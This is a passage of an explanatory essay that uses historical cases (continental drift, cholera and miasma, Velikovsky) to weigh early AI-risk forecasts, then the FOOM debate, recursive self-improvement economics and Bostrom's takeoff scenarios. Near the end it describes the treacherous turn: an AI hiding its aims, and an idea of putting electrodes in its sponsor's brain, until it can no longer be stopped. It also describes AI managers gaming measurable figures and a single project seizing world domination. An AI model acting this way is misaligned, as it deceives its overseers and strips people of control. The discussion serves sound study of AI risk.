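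Some geologists thought Wegener's supporters had won the argument long before most of their colleagues accepted continental drift. The Scientist's *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time* dates the effective proof to *Our Wandering Continents*, a 1937 book by the South African geologist Alexander du Toit. Most other geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, when new evidence came from magnetism and the sea floor. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they formed, and these records showed that parts of the crust had moved relative to one another. The ocean floor was found to be at most about 200 million years old, although some continental rock is billions of years old. Stripes of alternating magnetism ran parallel to the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, as they would if new sea floor formed there and moved away on both sides.

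Harry Hess, a geologist at Princeton, proposed in 1962 that sea floor spreads from the ridges and sinks back at deep trenches. In the resulting theory, plate tectonics, large slabs of the Earth's outer shell carry continents and sea floor together. Wegener was right that continents had moved, but he had imagined them ploughing through the sea floor like icebergs, which Jeffreys correctly argued was impossible.

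Like the early AI writers, Wegener was an outsider whom many experts dismissed and whose main claim later gained support. The precedent is imperfect because he had fossils and rocks that anybody could examine in 1912, whereas in 2001 nobody could point to a powerful AI that had escaped control. The early AI writers were making a claim about the future, so their case depended much more on reasoning.

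### The smell of cholera

Wegener's mistake about the forces that move continents did little damage because nobody could act on it. A mistaken theory of disease can do more, since people build cities according to it. In the mid-nineteenth century, many leading health officials in England believed that cholera spread through *miasma*, foul air from sewage and rotting waste. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes how the reformer Edwin Chadwick and others built policy on this belief.

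Believers in miasma, or foul air, had good statistics to support them. Cholera killed 14,593 people in London in 1848 and 1849. William Farr, who published the official figures on deaths, noticed that cholera deaths fell steadily with elevation, and in 1852 he published a law relating mortality to height above the Thames. Believers in miasma would have expected this, because foul air was supposed to stay close to the ground. The pattern held when cholera returned. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation*, a short medical note from early 1854, gives the deaths up to then in the new epidemic.

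| Average height of district above high water | Cholera deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| Under 20 feet | 31 |
| 20–40 feet | 16 |
| 40–60 feet | 11 |
| 60–80 feet | 4 |
| 80–100 feet | 3 |

According to the note, the death rate was nearly in inverse proportion to height. If the proportion were exact, height times death rate would be the same in every row. With the middle of each band as its height, the products are 310, 480, 550, 280 and 270. They vary by about a factor of two while the height increases ninefold, so the rule holds, but only roughly. The one exception was Marylebone, about 100 feet up, with 13 deaths per 100,000.

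An insurer could have profited from the rule. *Results of the Cholera in 1854*, published in 1855, calculates the premiums an office could have set in 1849 for the next epidemic. Insuring an average person's life for £1,000 would have cost £12 for someone living below 20 feet and £2 for someone above 100 feet. *Law of Cholera* reports that a Dr Duncan tested the relation in Liverpool at Farr's request and found it there too. A false theory had therefore produced a regularity that held in a second epidemic and a second city. The early AI writers could not claim as much for any of their mechanisms.

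The physician John Snow published a different explanation in 1849, having noticed that cholera spread among people who shared a water supply but not among people who shared only the air. Low ground in London tended to lie close to the filthy Thames, so a district's height could indicate the quality of its water. Even the official weekly returns, quoted in *The Health of London*, mentioned poor drainage and nearness to the dirtiest parts of the river. Snow's theory also allows for an exception like Marylebone, because people on high ground can still drink bad water.

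For several years the statistics could hardly have settled the matter, because officials recorded what believers in miasma thought important, such as elevation, but not where victims got their water. People look for evidence where their theory leads them to expect it, so a mechanism can escape testing without anybody intending it. In 1853 Farr became interested in Snow's idea and added the water supply to his published returns. He deserves credit for that, because the new column could help the rival theory.

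*Locating disease spread* describes two comparisons Snow made during the new epidemic. In south London he compared customers of two water companies. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake up the Thames, above where London's sewage entered, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew water contaminated by sewage. Lambeth's customers were less likely to die. In Soho, where an outbreak in 1854 killed more than 600 people, he worked out the victims' addresses and found that they clustered around a pump in Broad Street. The comparison of the companies is stronger evidence because it tests the water directly and height can't easily explain the result. Even so, few people accepted his theory until after his death (Snowise, 2021, *Memorials to John Snow*).

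### Good and bad measures from one mistake

According to the foul-air theory, preventing cholera meant getting the stink away from people. In the 1840s and 1850s, towns banned cesspits and sent waste from houses and streets straight into rivers, which made sense if the smell was the danger. But Londoners were drinking from the Thames, so if Snow was right, the reformers were putting cholera into the city's drinking water.

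Later the same aim led to a major public health success. In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so bad that Parliament paid for a network of sewers, designed by Joseph Bazalgette, to carry the waste to outlets downstream of the city. Many of its backers still feared the smell more than the water, but the sewers protected people anyway because they kept waste out of the drinking supply. When cholera came back in 1866, it was worst in the East End, which the new system did not yet fully serve.

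Both theories implied that sewage should be taken away from homes, so a reformer with the wrong theory could still do the right thing. But a believer in miasma saw the river as a convenient drain, while Snow's theory implied that the worst place to put sewage was in the river upstream of a water intake. A mistaken mechanism can kill people when it leads to a different action from the correct one, though it does no harm when both lead to the same action.

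This makes it hard to judge the reformers as simply right or wrong. They were right to make filth a priority, and without them the government might have built the sewers much later. They also deserve some blame for the harm done in the 1840s and 1850s, though less than if better evidence had been available from the start. After Snow published in 1849, anyone could read the case for checking the water, so a reformer who ignored the water in 1856 deserves more blame than one who ignored it in 1848.

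The same can happen in AI policy. Two people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous, but believe in different mechanisms, may both want to fund safety research and still disagree about whether a careful group should hurry to build the technology first.

### Velikovsky's hot planet

In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), Velikovsky claimed that Venus had been a comet that came close to the Earth in historical times. His main evidence was ancient peoples' stories of catastrophes. Time's *Venus on the Loose* offered the simpler explanation that many of these peoples lived in river valleys, suffered floods and exaggerated the big ones. Astronomers and physicists rejected Velikovsky's theory almost unanimously, since planets can't change their orbits in the way it required.

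Some of Velikovsky's claims still turned out to be correct. In a 1962 letter to the journal *Science*, *On the Recent Discoveries Concerning Jupiter and Venus*, the Princeton physicist Valentine Bargmann and the Columbia astronomer Lloyd Motz asked colleagues to acknowledge this, though both said they disagreed with his theories.

Velikovsky said in his book that the surface of Venus must be very hot, at a time when astronomers knew only that its cloud tops were at about −25 °C. As late as 1959, one estimate put the average surface temperature at 17.5 °C, a little above the Earth's. By 1961, radio measurements indicated almost 600 kelvin (more than 300 °C), and an astronomer who reviewed them admitted that this was much higher than anyone would have predicted.

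In a lecture at Princeton in October 1953, Velikovsky also said that Jupiter was cold but its gases were in motion, and that it probably sent out radio noise. In June 1954 he wrote to Albert Einstein, asking him to use his influence to have somebody check. Ten months later two radio astronomers, Bernard Burke and Kenneth Franklin, announced that they had detected strong radio signals from Jupiter. They had found the signals by chance and took several weeks to identify the source.

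Velikovsky made his predictions in public, before the discoveries, and against the expectations of most specialists. Bargmann and Motz made a persuasive case in their letter that he was first, but they also urged scientists to re-examine his other conclusions in view of these successes. That is a much bigger request, because it treats two correct predictions as a reason to trust the method that produced them.

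The astronomer Carl Sagan gave several reasons to refuse Velikovsky credit, which the velikovsky.info page *Velikovsky's predictions* reproduces from a 1977 book. One was that the predictions were vague. Every object warmer than absolute zero gives off radio waves, so "Jupiter emits radio noise" was bound to be true in some sense. Jupiter's signals are surprising because they come in bursts, and from charged particles trapped in its magnetic field rather than from heat. Velikovsky predicted none of this. Sagan concluded that none of Velikovsky's astronomical predictions was precise enough to be more than "a vague lucky guess".

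Sagan also argued that the Jupiter prediction had no real connection to the theory. Jupiter could have emitted radio waves even if Venus had never been a comet, and Velikovsky's only stated reason for expecting them was that the Sun and stars emit them too. The theory's connection to the heat of Venus is closer but confused. In letters to Physics Today in the early 1980s, critics and defenders were still arguing about what the theory implied. One defender objected that Sagan had calculated the temperature Venus would retain from a close pass by the Sun and got 79 kelvin, or about −194 °C. Sagan had found it odd that Velikovsky did not attribute the heat to Venus's birth from Jupiter, but another letter writer took that to be Velikovsky's explanation. When admirers and critics can't agree on how a theory leads to its best-known prediction, it's doubtful that it does. Sommerfeld's picture of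 the atom was also wrong, but it gave an exact formula that anyone could derive.

Velikovsky was also not the only person to predict that Venus was hot. In 1940 the astronomer Rupert Wildt had argued that carbon dioxide in the planet's atmosphere would trap heat. His estimate of the temperature was much too low, but he deserves the credit for explaining the heat because he identified the right cause, now called the greenhouse effect.

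People who assessed Velikovsky's record reached opposite conclusions. In 1963 Harry Hess, the geologist who had just explained how continents move, wrote to Velikovsky that he knew of no specific prediction of his that had since proved false. Sagan found "a host of claims" that were demonstrably false, such as the idea that the polar caps of Mars consist of carbon or carbohydrates. Hess seems to have had in mind only the few predictions that new instruments had tested, which would leave out the false claims Sagan found by judging the whole book.

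Hess thought Velikovsky made some correct predictions partly because he was "quite uninhibited by the prejudices and probability taboos" of other scientists. That is a compliment, but it also explains how somebody with a worthless theory could be right now and then. Somebody who ignores colleagues' opinions will make more claims they think improbable than a cautious astronomer would, and some will come true. Suppose a person makes twenty independent claims, each with only a 10% chance of being right. The chance that at least two are right is about 61%. Admirers who remember two correct claims and forget eighteen wrong ones will overrate the person's foresight.

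### Three tests

The three cases suggest three questions to ask about anyone whose conclusion has survived better than the mechanism behind it.

1. Was there evidence for the conclusion that did not depend on the mechanism?
2. Did the mechanism steer what people did?
3. Could the hits have been luck?

We can answer the question about evidence by setting aside the mechanism and seeing what still supports the conclusion. Wegener keeps nearly all his evidence, while Velikovsky keeps none. Farr's link between elevation and cholera deaths survives without miasma, but then it is no longer evidence for miasma. The early AI writers keep their argument from high stakes and small odds, but it rests on someone's estimate of the odds rather than on observations like Wegener's fossils. Later evidence that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend is closer to the fossil evidence, but it can't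 justify confidence that people held before it existed.

Whether a mechanism steered action is a separate question from whether the argument needed it. People can drop a mechanism from their argument and still spend money and choose projects as if it were true. To find out whether they did, one has to ask where somebody with the same priority but a different mechanism would have acted differently. What people measured also matters, as it did for the officials who recorded height but not water. A mistake that changed no decision did little harm.

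Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out. A fair test would count every claim a person made before the outcome was known, including the ones that failed, and check whether the person's reasons really led to each claim, since people can attach a theory to a guess. Nobody makes such a list unprompted, because supporters and opponents each collect only the claims that help their case. Most of what Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom claimed is in dated publications, so at least their successes and failures can both be counted.

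## An AI that improves itself

The rest of the early argument depends on the claim that AI would improve itself. That claim also has the best record to check, because Yudkowsky defended it in a long public debate in 2008, in which he and his opponent also made other predictions.

In 1965, Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He did not say in that passage who would build the machine, how much hardware it would need or how long the explosion would take. He also did not state that his argument works only if each new machine can find further improvements after its predecessors have used up the easy ones. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, there is no explosion.

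Yudkowsky expected a small group to write the seed AI, and in 2006 the Singularity Institute was asking for money on its website to create one. By 2008 he was calling the takeoff "FOOM", and he still expected it to take weeks or hours and to happen inside a single system. He reasoned that farming, science and computers had made people more productive without giving anyone a bigger brain or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and code. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post of December 1, 2008, he argued that such a process should either flatline or FOOM, and that progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

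Another of his posts, *What I Think If Not Why*, describes an AI that becomes able to improve itself and then quickly gets close to the limits of its hardware. A commenter objected that the ability to improve yourself doesn't necessarily start a cascade. Economists later expressed much the same objection as a formula.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from late 2008, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and some later material. Both thought machine intelligence would matter enormously and would probably arrive within the century, but they disagreed about whether one system could race ahead of everybody else by improving itself.

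Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help improve other tools. It plans to keep its best tools to itself, use them to make better ones, and stay closed until it can "take over the world". He asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. Tools do help improve one another, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly, and no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

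He then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. Engelbart's team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 showed the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. He had foreseen what computer tools would look like and had led a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the plan, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool was implausible, a small group of AI minds would be any different.

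Yudkowsky answered that the difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers a little but didn't change their brains. The distinction is reasonable, and the Engelbart case doesn't refute it, but the case does show that someone can correctly identify a loop of improvement and still badly overrate its strength.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most sharply about what an AI would need. Yudkowsky thought it would mainly need good algorithms. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996. In the 2011 debate he said that "about ten" insights were still missing, and that it might be only one or two. Hanson thought an AI would need enormous stores of knowledge (which he called content), many small improvements, and a lot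 of computing power.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on LessWrong, goes through the predictions on which strong evidence had come in. The reviewer compared the two men by asking whose readers would have been more surprised by what followed.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who looked better by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress depend on huge computing power? | No, mostly on algorithms | Yes, to a large extent | Hanson |
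| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI programs or software copies of human brains? | AI programs | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will developers be able to share improvements between AI systems? | Hardly, because designs differ too much | Yes, because designs will converge | Hanson, though some readers disagreed |
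| Does an AI need what humanity has already learned? | Not much, given the right design | Yes | Disputed |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Disputed |

The reviewer thought Hanson's record was probably a little better overall, and that a reader who weighted the questions differently could call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. Some commenters favored Yudkowsky, and one thought he "largely comes off better" despite his contempt for large, simple neural networks. The six questions test the beliefs about AI that made FOOM seem more or less likely to each man, but not FOOM itself.

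### Computing power, Cyc and human knowledge

Hanson was most clearly right about computing power, although he wrote less about it than Yudkowsky did. After the 2011 debate he wrote that successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set off the modern boom in AI. Its makers used graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled roughly every six months.

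In 2013 Yudkowsky allowed that a large organisation might develop AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, but he found the scenario hard to analyse because he expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms". He later said the field depended on computing power because its researchers weren't clever enough to do without it. That may be true, but it replaces a forecast of what people would do with a claim about what ideal programmers could do, and nothing that has happened since 2008 could count against that claim.

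Algorithms did matter a great deal. One commenter on the review argued that if somebody had sent the 2017 paper on transformers, the network design behind modern language models, back to 2008, people would have got far even with the hardware of the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The computing power used in training runs has grown faster, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010. So Yudkowsky identified a real source of progress, but he mistakenly treated the larger one, computing power, as nearly optional.

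Hanson's worst judgment was about Cyc, a project started by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat believed that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, so people should first type in a vast number of facts by hand. In *I Heart CYC*, also posted on December 1, 2008, Hanson found this theory plausible and praised the "truly spectacular" size and scope of the database. Yudkowsky proposed replacing all the English words in a program with meaningless symbols to see what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would turn out to contain almost no knowledge of the real world, because most of its apparent knowledge was in the reader's understanding of the words. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc would not lead to much. After the 2011 debate, Hanson conceded that Lenat might have collected too little content, or the wrong kind.

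Hanson was wrong about Cyc, but his reason for liking it was partly right. He expected AI systems that could use Cyc to arrive well before any that could make sense of ordinary human writing, and the opposite happened. Language models learned from enormous quantities of ordinary writing and never needed the database. But they did need the knowledge people had already written down, which is what Hanson meant by content. Like the early AI writers, he made a broad claim that did well and proposed a specific mechanism that failed.

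Yudkowsky disputes even the broad claim. His best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content, and Go is a closed game with fixed rules. DeepMind's program for the more complicated video game StarCraft II did start from human games, and the most general systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learned from a large share of everything humans have written. Hanson's position is stronger on present evidence, but a system that discovered most of science without human texts would make Yudkowsky's stronger.

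Yudkowsky has claimed more than once that later events favoured his side of the debate over Hanson's. He points to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that handled many different tasks with one fairly simple design. Hanson, he says, expected developers to need separate work for each task. He also recalls telling Hanson at the time that humans design cars without a special part of the brain for cars. The reviewer searched the 730-page collection for that argument and couldn't find it. The reviewer did find a similar prediction by Yudkowsky, that human-level AI would be able to work in many fields, but not that its design would be simple. Yudkowsky himself has admitted that neural networks improved faster and earlier than the picture he had defended against Hanson. That admission is fair, and it weakens his use of GPT-3 as evidence for his side, since he had not expected it either.

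### When improvement feeds on itself

After the debate, Yudkowsky tried to state the question exactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He noted that many people had questioned Good's "unquestionably", and he treated the strength of the effect as an open problem. He introduced the problem with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago.

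When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next generation. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought their reactor to k = 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut it down 28 minutes later. The growth was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k but no delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

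Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent of k is for intelligence, and described three possibilities.

- **Below 1, a fizzle.** Each gain in ability costs far more work than the one before, so an AI that works on itself gets less and less for its effort.
- **Slightly above 1, a combustion.** AI adds to economic growth, which speeds up over months or years, and no single system gets far ahead. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
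- **Far above 1, an explosion.** One system quickly makes itself vastly more capable. This was his own view, and he supported it partly with human evolution, which did not seem to need ever longer periods to produce each gain in intelligence.

He gave a formula for the fizzle, in which an AI that does an amount of work w on itself gains only log(w) in ability, adds this gain to the original w and tries again. If w is 100, the first gain is 4.605, the second is 4.650 and the third is 4.651, and further attempts change almost nothing.

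The economists' version replaces ability with the efficiency of AI algorithms, which is easier to measure. Efficiency doubles when developers can get the same results with half the computing power. In the simplest case, AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling their efficiency is like doubling the number of researchers. Progress then speeds up if, and only if, each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles efficiency.

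The next table uses invented numbers to show why. Each round of research doubles the total, so each round needs twice as much work as the one before, and the first takes 12 months. Every round triples efficiency in one run and multiplies it by only 1.5 in the other.

| Round | Work needed | Months, if each round triples efficiency | Efficiency afterwards | Months, if each round multiplies it by 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
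|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.0 | 3 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.0 | 9 | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.3 | 27 | 21.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.6 | 81 | 28.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 2.4 | 243 | 37.9 | 7.6 |

Round 2 requires twice as much work as round 1. In the first run, the AI researchers are three times as productive, so round 2 takes two-thirds as long, and each later round is again a third shorter. The total stays under 36 months however many rounds there are. In the second run, the researchers are only 1.5 times as productive, so each round takes a third longer than the last. Efficiency keeps rising, but the five rounds take more than nine and a half years. If each round exactly doubled efficiency, every round would take 12 months.

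Both runs have a machine that designs better machines, as Good assumed, but the intelligence explosion he predicted follows in only one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject his claim that it would "unquestionably" follow. They add that in industries from farming to computer chips, new ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required more and more research.

### Is the loop strong enough?

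Real AI research still depends on people, and on chips for running experiments, so making AI more efficient doesn't raise research effort one for one. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to AI ability × response of AI ability to efficiency > 1

Each "response" is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. They put the return to research at about 1, because both efficiency and the inputs to research had been roughly tripling each year. They measure AI ability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. On that scale the last number is about 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means every extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

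To estimate how close the companies are, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, so productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself over that period, even using the engineers' figure, which the economists think is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

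The result is fragile. They also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of making a model improves tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which the same 9% exceeds. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing that fast, the return to research is lower than it looks. Nobody outside the companies can say which error is bigger.

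Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI may speed up one part of the process and leave another as the bottleneck. Software that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can only double in speed, however clever its programmer. AI may also get rapidly better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as writing faster code, while barely improving at judging which research is worth doing. In each case, progress would speed up and then slow down.

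Money creates another loop. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy more chips, which make better AI. This loop was running before AI could do any research, and it looks much more like Hanson's picture of a whole economy improving together than like a lone program rewriting itself.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

By autumn 2026 the leading companies were publishing figures, nearly all self-reported, on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Its staff still supervised the work, and its own models made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled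 researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

Cunningham and colleagues collected other measures. Anthropic counted eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. An April 2026 model beat the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. On some optimisation problems, models did better than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models often failed at complicated debugging.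 Two researchers outside the big companies let AI attempt four research projects on its own and found weaknesses in both its choice of ideas and its execution of them.

These measures all suggest that AI is becoming more widely used and more useful, which is probably true even if companies exaggerate the increase. None of them shows that AI has sped up AI progress. An engineer who writes code four times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish.

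In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an ordinary AI product to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so after one prompt, with no further help. When he asked it to improve the model, it tried several changes, apparently with some success. The small model was far less capable than the system that had made it, mainly because an ordinary user gets very little computing power. AI can therefore already carry out many of the steps in building AI, but Conitzer found it unclear whether an AI could design a significantly better successor on its own.

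In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list conditions under which companies should go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the group soon had to ask what the term meant. If it covers AI that speeds up the work while people still do some of the steps, he thinks it has already happened. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement, which nobody has reported. Conitzer quotes their expectation that even then most people would experience change at the pace of "the bottlenecks", since a faster laboratory can't speed up a drug trial that takes decades. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had imagined an AI that would email DNA sequences to a laboratory and soon have its own molecular factories.

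### Wrong, or not yet?

How well Good's general version has survived depends partly on what "recursive self-improvement" means. If it means that AI contributes to better AI, he was right, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost every technology has improved itself by such a loose definition. People used computers to design better computers long before 2026. Good deserves more credit than that, because he saw that machines could take over research, and companies now measure how much of it machines do. He was wrong that an explosion must follow, and wrong about the date.

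Yudkowsky's detailed version has held up worse. Nobody reached today's systems by writing a seed AI, and their ability to do research came from very large training runs, not from a small team with ten insights and a desktop computer. A mind that runs on a desktop may still be possible, but the forecast of how AI would be built was wrong. The mistake also affected what people did, since someone who shared Cade's 1966 view that the machine would take a major national effort would hardly have asked donors to pay a small charity to build it.

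Yudkowsky's claim that AI self-improvement must either flatline or accelerate explosively ("FOOM") now looks weaker. AI has been helping to build better AI since at least 2025, and so far progress has neither stopped nor exploded. He can fairly reply that people are still involved, so AI isn't yet really improving itself, but then his claim barely applies to the industry's current stage.

The forecast of FOOM, a takeoff in weeks or hours, has not yet been tested, because people still take part in the research. It would fail if AI did all the research for a year, with far more research effort than people had ever supplied, and progress did not speed up. An acceleration over several years, with many companies at similar levels of progress, would support Good's argument and the combustion that Yudkowsky associated with Hanson, and count against FOOM.

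Researchers can estimate the three parts of the feedback condition now, before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies for the missing numbers, above all how much computing power they give to AI that does research and how fast their algorithms improve. With yearly figures, outsiders could see whether the product was rising towards 1 or had stalled below it. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked for theories of self-improvement that past and future observations could falsify. This theory qualifies, but the companies keep most of the observations private.

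## A sudden leap by one project

Even if AI does start to speed up AI research, many companies could benefit at once. Bostrom worried more about a single project pulling so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Much of the case for catastrophe in *Superintelligence* rests on that possibility, but many people who share his concern about AI no longer rely on it.

### Bostrom's three speeds

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom distinguished three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

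He explained the speed with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), which Katja Grace wrote for her online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises his reasoning about both. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow, first because a human-level machine would attract interest and money, and later because the project would reach a "crossover", after which the system did most of the work of improving itself. Meanwhile, recalcitrance might fall, because developers might find one last key insight, buy far more hardware, or let the machine read the whole internet. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

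Grace doubted the argument that growing effort would soon bring a project to crossover, and gave Google as an example. If Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time. Google's next improvement would then arrive only 1.0005 times as fast.

A commenter on her summary asked why anybody would have a human-level machine that had not already read most of the internet. Developers did train language models on a large share of human writing, and buy enormous amounts of hardware, while the models were still far below human ability. So two of the sudden gains that Bostrom imagined had largely happened in advance.

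### What the leap made possible

In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Grace gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with that advantage could set up a "singleton", a single agency able to make decisions for the whole world. Bostrom noted that past leading projects were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

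A lead of that size matters much more in a fast takeoff. If one project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes while its rival is still almost six months from starting. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival is nine and a half years into its own takeoff when the leader finishes. Bostrom added that the rival might still be far weaker then, because progress could be fastest at the end.

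A leap would also stop people from learning by trial and error. They usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing it. If the first AI powerful enough to be dangerous is also too powerful to stop, they have to solve alignment before they build it.

A sudden leap would also give an AI a chance to hide its aims. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn, and *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints his account. He argued that becoming smarter makes a dumb AI safer but a smart AI more dangerous. In his story, AI spreads gradually for years. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but the accidents become rarer as the systems improve, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a seed AI in a closed environment, and it behaves better as it gets smarter. They release it, and once it is strong enough,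 it stops cooperating and pursues its own goal.

The AI need not have planned this from the start. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it does this by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If the sponsor could still stop it, the AI would keep the idea to itself.

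The story begins with years of ordinary products, so their arrival does not count against it. But it requires an AI to become good at hiding its aims before people catch a less skilled one trying to do so.

### Can a small group outgrow the world?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano contributed a dissent to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread through the world. He argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and that it normally gains more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

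The commenter diegocaleiro thought this requirement was too strong, since a project could take over by stealing wealth or by dominating only the world's armies. Christiano answered that governments would be more likely to seize a very rich company's assets than the company would be to steal the world's wealth without serious repercussions.

Other readers argued over precedents. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred men, but they also had help from disease and local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI would find human allies too. In 1945 the United States might have used its lead in atomic bombs to dominate the world, but Grace pointed out that it was already a large part of the world, not a small group. None of these cases involved a laboratory overtaking everybody else by being better at research.

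### Danger without a leap

Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) from work he did at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He found that Bostrom relied on a "discontinuity", a sudden jump in what an AI system can do, to conclude that existential catastrophe is a likely outcome. Without the jump, he argued, it is much harder to show that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that trial and error would fail, or that a treacherous turn is likely.

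He found that Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump but still worried about alignment. They argued that if people put advanced AI to work throughout the economy before solving alignment, human values would eventually lose their influence over the future. The important gap in their argument is between AI systems and people, rather than between the best AI and the next best as in Bostrom's, so no single AI has to beat the others.

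The philosopher Will MacAskill, in an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, summed up Christiano's picture as one in which AI systems slightly out of line with human interests gain more and more power, until "you kind of get what you can measure". For example, an AI manager told to improve a hospital's figures might do so without improving patients' health. One such manager would do limited harm, but a society that had handed most decisions to AI managers could find it hard to take back control.

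The obvious objection is that people could correct the early, weak systems. One commenter on Adamczewski's summary replied that a fault can be visible and still hard to fix, and that people will keep using a faulty system while it is "aligned enough" to be useful. Another described decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on people failing repeatedly, whereas Bostrom's version needs only one failure.

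| | Sudden leap | Gradual progress |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains power | One project, or its AI | Many AI systems, or the companies and states that run them |
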